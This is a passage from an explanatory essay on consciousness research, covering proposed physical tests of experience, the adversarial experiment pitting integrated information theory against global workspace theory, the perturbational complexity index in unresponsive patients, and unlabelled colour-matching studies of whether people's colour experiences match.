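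It is also harder to extend the method to other species. If fish show several of the abilities that go with consciousness in humans, and the same tricks disrupt them, Mckilliam would count this as compelling evidence that fish process information in the way that gives us experience. But Schwitzgebel reports in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* that Michel has since challenged such inferences, and finds the challenge convincing. The method is even harder to apply to Commander Data, because we already know he doesn't share the mechanism.

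### Would experience leave a trace in physics?

Kleiner and Hoel mention another way to test a theory of experience. If experience affects matter in ways that the physical facts alone wouldn't lead us to expect, the theory can make predictions about matter. Researchers could test those predictions without first inferring what anyone is experiencing.

In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2026) follows William James, who thought the harmony between experience and behaviour would be an implausible coincidence if experience had no effects. If it does have effects and the known laws of physics leave them out, there should be new laws of motion to find. Kent gives this a probability of 0.2, and gives 0.15 to the further hypothesis that the new laws would let us build an effective consciousness meter. So he thinks that if such laws exist, there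 is a 75 per cent chance they would let us build one.

He also says that the effects must be very subtle, because existing physics describes living creatures well. Detecting such subtle effects would take many trials. Suppose existing physics predicts that a quantum event will happen half the time, and experience changes that probability by a small amount *e*. Researchers would need about 6.25/*e*² trials to detect the change at five standard errors. A change of one in a thousand would take about six million trials, and a change of one in a million would take about six trillion.

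Experimenters would also need to know precisely what ordinary physics predicts. Nobody can calculate this for a living brain, so a small anomaly in one would be easy to miss or to attribute to something else. A quantum computer is much easier to predict, and Kent mentions a proposal to look for anomalies in one. But if none were found, we might conclude only that the computer had no experiences. Other proposals involve living organisms, or human observers who watch the outcomes of quantum experiments.

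Even a clear anomaly would not be enough to show that experience was involved, since it might be due to some unknown physical property unrelated to experience. We would have more reason to connect it with experience if it appeared when people reported being conscious, vanished under anaesthesia, and varied with what they said they felt. A law that explained all this with few assumptions could then give us the way to measure experience that we lacked in the example of the patient. But nobody has such a law, and Kent says he is still struggling even to sketch a model in which experience has the right effects.

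### Which obstacles could go away

Better methods can remove many errors in people's reports. Researchers already correct for participants who say "not seen" whenever they are unsure, and they may learn to detect people who are wrong about their mental images. Researchers can also get theorists to be more specific. For example, global workspace theorists haven't said how much information sharing counts as a workspace, so it is unclear whether a garden snail has one, even though information travels widely through its nervous system. Some unresponsive patients recover and can say what they remember, but a patient who remembers nothing may still have had experiences while unresponsive.

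We don't yet know whether calibration will lead everyone to the same measure, because that depends on whether experience is associated with one mechanism or several. We also don't know how far we can extend a measure to animals. An octopus, for example, shares some mechanisms with us and lacks others, and we can't yet tell which ones matter.

The obstacle in Data's case looks permanent if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Two laws could then match for every person and every physical event but differ on Data's experience, and no observation of him would favour either. Levine's hydraulic alien raises the same question for someone who thinks that pain is a physical state, so the problem doesn't depend on dualism. Physics has a similar problem. Kent points out that one well-known alternative to standard quantum theory, in its usual form, makes no testable predictions that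 differ from the standard theory's. Physicists can accept this more easily, because neither theory leaves them unsure whether something is in pain.

Kent's new laws would remove this obstacle, and so might the concept that Nagel hopes for. If we understood why N goes with the taste of chocolate, we could work out whether Data's circuits had what that taste requires, just as someone who understands why fire needs oxygen doesn't have to test every airtight room. We would still have to test the theory on people first. But the regularity view rules out such understanding, so people who hold it have more reason than Nagel to think that some laws about experience can never be tested.

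## What experiments have found about brain and experience

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years someone would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain. Koch conceded in 2023. According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*, the results of a large experiment comparing two leading theories supported his concession.

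The bet was only about finding a neural correlate. Koch could have won without anyone understanding why the neural signature comes with experience, so Chalmers could have lost and still believed in the Hard Problem. Chalmers's win suggests that the entries on the complete list are harder to find than Koch expected. People can accept this whether they attribute the Hard Problem to missing concepts or to limits on what we can investigate.

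### Two theories and 256 people

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and agree beforehand which results would count against each theory. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Our Structured Adversarial Collaboration Projects* describes a $30 million programme to support up to five of these projects on consciousness. The first project to produce results compared integrated information theory with global workspace theory. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reported that neither theory won outright in the early results. The full paper appeared in *Nature* two years later, and its authors include Koch, Chalmers and the leading proponents of both theories.

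Supporters of integrated information theory expect the network with the most integrated information to lie mainly at the back of the cortex. In global workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in making information conscious. The brain does this by suddenly amplifying the information and broadcasting it widely, an event called ignition.

For *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues showed pictures to 256 people. They scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, from three angles, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They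 had to respond only to two rare targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, so the researchers could study how the brain responds to pictures that people see but have no reason to report. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people were conscious of such pictures.

Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. They tested three predictions that both camps had registered in advance.

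| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about what someone sees? | The back of the cortex; adding prefrontal activity tells us nothing more | The prefrontal cortex too | Both areas distinguish faces from objects, but only the back reliably distinguishes angles |
| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasts; the prefrontal cortex responds only to the appearance |
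| Which areas synchronise? | Visual areas at the back, throughout | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The agreed measure supports neither |

To test the first prediction, the researchers trained a computer program to detect from brain activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object. The program was right more than 95 per cent of the time using the electrodes at the back of the cortex, and about 70 per cent of the time using the prefrontal electrodes (guessing would give 50). But it could not detect from the prefrontal electrodes which way a face was turned, although people could plainly see this.

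The second prediction caused global workspace theory the most trouble. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the expected pair of responses, one when the picture appeared and one when it disappeared. Insensitive equipment is unlikely to be the reason, since the same analysis found such pairs in visual areas, and many prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when the picture appeared. A person's experience changes when a blank screen replaces a face, so workspace theorists have to explain how the workspace registers that change.

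Integrated information theory passed its agreed test on duration, though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. Information about the angle of a face faded after half a second, even when the face remained visible. The theory failed most clearly on the third prediction, because visual areas synchronised only briefly and at lower frequencies than it predicts. The patients had just 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas, so this part of the test was weak, but the magnetic recordings didn't show the predicted pattern either. An additional exploratory measure showed brief connections between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, as workspace theorists expected.

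### How the two camps responded

Supporters of integrated information theory said the results agreed with their main claim, that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness, but acknowledged that their third prediction had failed. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists published their own reading of the data. Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* reports that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea of adversarial collaboration, had warned the team not to expect anyone to change their mind.

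Both theories survived partly because their claims can be separated, not just because their supporters are stubborn. Each has a mathematical or computational core and a separate claim about where in the human brain to find what the core describes. Nobody can yet test the cores directly, so Ferrante and colleagues tested the claims about the brain. They point out that theorists can revise those claims and keep the cores. A law linking experience to integrated information, for example, wouldn't mention the back of the cortex. The experiment therefore tested an assumption about which human brain areas each theory's candidate psychophysical law picks out, not the law itself.

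The experiment found a modest set of regularities. While someone looks at a picture, areas at the back of the brain carry detailed information about it, some of it for as long as the picture lasts, and prefrontal areas briefly carry information about what kind of thing it is. Since everyone saw every picture clearly, the experiment couldn't show what distinguishes seeing from not seeing. *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, by members of the same team, addresses that question. In that study, people play an absorbing video game and sometimes fail to notice the faces and objects that occasionally appear in the background.

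Neither diagnosis of the Hard Problem predicted any of these results. Nagel takes no position on when the prefrontal cortex should respond, and Gamez would accept whatever regularities the experiments found.

In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), two members of the team, Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts, question the common assumption that waking experience is a continuous stream, which they think is holding the field back. They suggest that experience may be more like ragtime, with an uneven rhythm. Other researchers, they report, blame the lack of progress on shifting concepts, imprecise measurements, or the fact that only the subject has direct access to an experience. If Fallon and Pitts are right, the angle of a face may have faded from people's experience when it faded from their brains, in which case the theory did not fail as it seemed to.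 To find out, researchers would need to know what people were experiencing from moment to moment, but asking them would change what they were attending to. Even if Fallon and Pitts are right, their idea would change only which experience we pair with which brain activity, and we still wouldn't know why the two go together.

### The other collaborations

According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, only this project had published results by September 2025. The paper also describes the approach as unlikely to cover the whole field, because each project takes years, is expensive and compares only a few of more than two dozen theories. Two other projects have since published papers describing experiments, but not yet their results.

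One of these projects, INTREPID, compares integrated information theory with two theories that treat perception as a kind of prediction (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025, *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*). According to one of these, active inference, our experience changes only when we actively sample the world, for instance by moving our eyes or shifting our attention. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, plan to test this with an illusion in which a moving pattern makes a stationary spot seem to vanish. People will either look towards where the spot was or keep their eyes still while the whole display moves, which moves the image across the retina in the same way. If active inference is right, the spot should reappear sooner when people move their eyes.

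Finding no difference would count heavily against the theory. Finding one may do little to distinguish the theories, because the other two predict either the same difference or none, and with less confidence. The researchers plan to weight each prediction by how confident its supporters were and combine the results of all the experiments.

Another INTREPID experiment studies the blind spot that everyone has where the optic nerve leaves the eye, an area with no light-sensitive cells. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, integrated information theory predicts that differences in how neurons are connected will distort a person's experience of space even if the neurons are inactive. Few other theorists would expect inactive neurons to affect experience, so a positive result would be surprising.

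*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the second project, which compares the same two theories as the *Nature* paper but in mice and non-human primates. Researchers can record from individual neurons in these animals far more freely than in people, but the animals can't say what they see. So if a theory's predictions fail in mice, the theory may be wrong, or the experimenters may have misjudged what the mice experience.

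Both theories also emphasise the cortex, but not everyone accepts that experience needs one. Freeman, in *The Tantalizing Possibility Of Locating Consciousness In The Brain*, describes experiments from the 1920s onwards in which physiologists removed the cortex from dozens of cats. Mice genetically modified to lack a cortex can eat, swim, groom themselves and learn simple mazes. Freeman finds it hard to imagine that such animals experience nothing. The experiments on people can't refute this intuition, because every participant had a cortex.

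### Are these theories of the same thing?

Some critics think no experiment of this kind will decide between the theories. Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, observes that both camps treated the *Nature* results as partial vindication, and argues that the experiment was not at fault. On a strong reading of integrated information theory, consciousness *is* integrated information, whereas global workspace theory began as an account of how the brain broadcasts information. Yang argues that experiments rarely settle disagreements about what consciousness is, rather than what it does.

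*Illuminating consciousness* similarly argues that integrated information theory is meant to answer the Hard Problem, while global workspace theory mainly explains how information becomes available for report and offers less explanation of why this should feel like anything. Different evidence therefore counts for and against each theory. Both could be true if the prefrontal cortex makes information available for report and the back of the cortex produces the experience.

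Yang's explanation fits only part of what happened. The failed predictions were about timing and synchrony, not metaphysics, and the two camps had agreed in advance what failure would mean. The theories survived mainly because those predictions didn't follow from their core claims. But if theorists ever agree on all the facts about broadcasting and integration and still disagree about which of the two is experience, Yang will be right that no further experiment of this sort can help. Yang recommends setting that question aside and modelling what conscious access does, which would be progress on an easy problem.

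Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that Adrian Owen and Melvyn Goodale argue in the journal *Neuron* that the grand theories are too vague and flexible for experiments to refute them decisively, and that careful experiments have done more for the field. They want researchers to collect reliable data first and then build theories on it, as physicists did with falling bodies and spectral lines. Gamez favours a similar programme, but reliable data are hard to collect while researchers disagree about who is conscious.

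### Measuring the brain's response to a pulse

Researchers can calculate the perturbational complexity index without asking a person anything. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the steps. Researchers hold a magnetic coil against the head and send a brief pulse into the cortex. Electrodes on the scalp (62 in that study) record the brain's response for 300 milliseconds. From the recording, the researchers estimate which parts of the cortex responded at each moment and write the result as a grid of ones and zeros. They then measure how much a computer can compress the grid. A repeating string like 01010101 compresses more than an irregular one. The less the grid compresses, the higher the index.

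The idea comes from integrated information theory. *'Consciousnessoids'* explains that the index should be low if the response stays near the coil, because the brain's parts are then not working together. It should also be low if the response spreads widely but every area responds in the same way. Only a response that reaches many areas and differs between them gives a high value.

Researchers tested the index on people who could say what they had experienced. It was high when they were awake, and low in dreamless sleep and under several anaesthetics, after which they reported no experience. It stayed high under a large dose of ketamine, when people don't respond to anything but often describe vivid dreams afterwards. So the index seems to track experience, or at least remembered experience, and not just whether someone responds.

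The work that introduced the index also included patients who can't report whether they are conscious. Patients in a vegetative state are awake but show no outward sign of awareness, while minimally conscious patients show faint or inconsistent signs. Vegetative patients scored between 0.19 and 0.31, and minimally conscious patients between 0.32 and 0.49. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues later studied the index in patients with these diagnoses in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020).

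The two ranges don't overlap, but they almost touch, so the index reveals little about a patient whose score is near the boundary. Its accuracy is also hard to determine in unresponsive patients. With sleepers and anaesthetised volunteers, researchers can count how often the index conflicts with what people say afterwards. With unresponsive patients, they can usually compare it only with a doctor's bedside diagnosis, which they hope to improve on. If a patient diagnosed as vegetative has a high index, either the doctor missed that the patient is conscious or the index is wrong.

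Twenty years ago, Owen's team asked a vegetative patient in a brain scanner to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home, and her brain responded just as healthy people's brains do. Some later patients could answer yes-or-no questions by imagining one activity for yes and the other for no. These patients are in effect reporting again, so researchers can partly check the index against what the patients communicate. Researchers can conclude much less when a patient fails the task, since the patient may be in pain but unable to understand the instructions.

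In human beings, a complex response to a pulse goes with being conscious. It is reasonable to extend this finding to unresponsive patients, because their brains, though damaged, are of the same kind as those on which researchers tested the index. Extending it further is much riskier. *'Consciousnessoids'* discusses using the index on cerebral organoids, which are small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a dish. No organoid has ever reported anything, so nobody knows what value of the index, if any, would mean that one was conscious.

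The index counts somewhat against Owen and Goodale's view, since a grand theory inspired one of the field's more useful measures. It doesn't confirm that theory, though, because it doesn't calculate Φ, and a workspace theorist would also expect a conscious brain's response to be widespread and varied. As for the two diagnoses, the index is the sort of regularity that Gamez hopes for, but a crude one. It helps researchers judge whether someone is having an experience, but not whether she is tasting chocolate or mint. Compressing a grid of ones and zeros also doesn't help us understand why she tastes anything at all.

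### Matching colours without labels

Researchers can study the character of experience by asking how similar experiences are to one another. To compare two people's colour experiences in this way, they usually assume that a red patch gives both people the same experience, and then check whether other colours fit. But whether the red patch looks the same to both people is part of what they want to find out.

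Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, avoided the assumption. They recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind, and confirmed this with an online test. Each person judged how different the colours looked in some of the possible pairs from a set of 93. The researchers pooled the judgments of groups of 128 people to work out how far apart each group found any two colours. Then they removed the colour names and had a computer match one group's colours to another's using only these distances. This is like matching the towns on two unlabelled maps of the same country using only the distances between them.

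The computer looks for the matching that gives the smallest value of

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

Here *D*ᵢⱼ is how different the first group finds colours *i* and *j*, and *D*′ₖₗ is how different the second group finds colours *k* and *l*. Γᵢₖ is the strength with which the computer pairs *i* with *k*. The sum over all the colours is small if colours that one group finds similar are paired with colours that the other group finds similar. The researchers then put the names back to see how often the computer had paired a colour with itself, and repeated the procedure with 20 random pairs of groups.

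| Groups compared | Correct colour was the best match | Correct colour was among the best five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Guessing | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The failure to match typical with colour-blind groups is informative, because a more ordinary comparison would have made them look fairly similar. In one pair, the two sets of distances correlated at 0.66. But the colour-blind group placed reds and greens close together, which seems to have been enough to prevent a match.

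The results count against one simple kind of inversion. Suppose tomatoes look to Ben the way grass looks to everyone else, and grass looks to him the way tomatoes do, but his other colours are normal. Green is more like turquoise than red is, so he should reveal the swap by judging tomatoes to be closer to turquoise than grass is. Swapping red and green would leave all the similarities between colours unchanged, as Chalmers had suggested it might, only if the arrangement of colours were symmetrical. In that case, the computer should often have settled on the mirror image of the correct matching, but it didn't. This gives us some reason to think that nobody could have ordinary colours swapped in this way without it affecting their judgments, apart perhaps from small shifts between neighbouring shades.

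A more thorough inversion could still go undetected. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, argues that if I see red differently from you, I may see every other colour differently too, while the similarities between my colours stay the same as yours. Ben might see a set of colours that nobody else has ever seen, arranged just like ours, or he might be a zombie. Kawakita and colleagues accept this, and regard a match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences.

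*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* applied the same method to language models' judgments about colours and found that they correspond to people's. Kawakita and colleagues don't conclude that the models see colours. People's judgments might also depend partly on what they have learned about colours, not only on how colours look to them, so similar judgments may not mean similar experiences. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, raise a related doubt about a study reporting that children's colour experiences have much the same structure as adults'. They think it is unclear what such judgments reveal about experience, and that noisier data from younger children can explain the apparent differences between ages.

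The study also compared groups rather than individuals, because each person judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs and the researchers had to pool the answers. A few people with inverted colours in a group of 128 would hardly have changed the average. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing individuals would take more than 4,000 judgments from each person.

Other researchers compare brains directly. Puiu (2025), in *Does My Red Look Like Your Red?*, reports that the neuroscientists Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels found that different people's brains process colours in surprisingly similar ways. This may be better evidence against a thorough inversion than any number of judgments, provided that the same brain states go with the same experiences in everyone. Chalmers and Nagel both accept that, Chalmers because he thinks laws connect the two and Nagel because he thinks neither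 can occur without the other. Both would therefore expect people with similar brains to see similar colours, so finding that they do would not favour either view.
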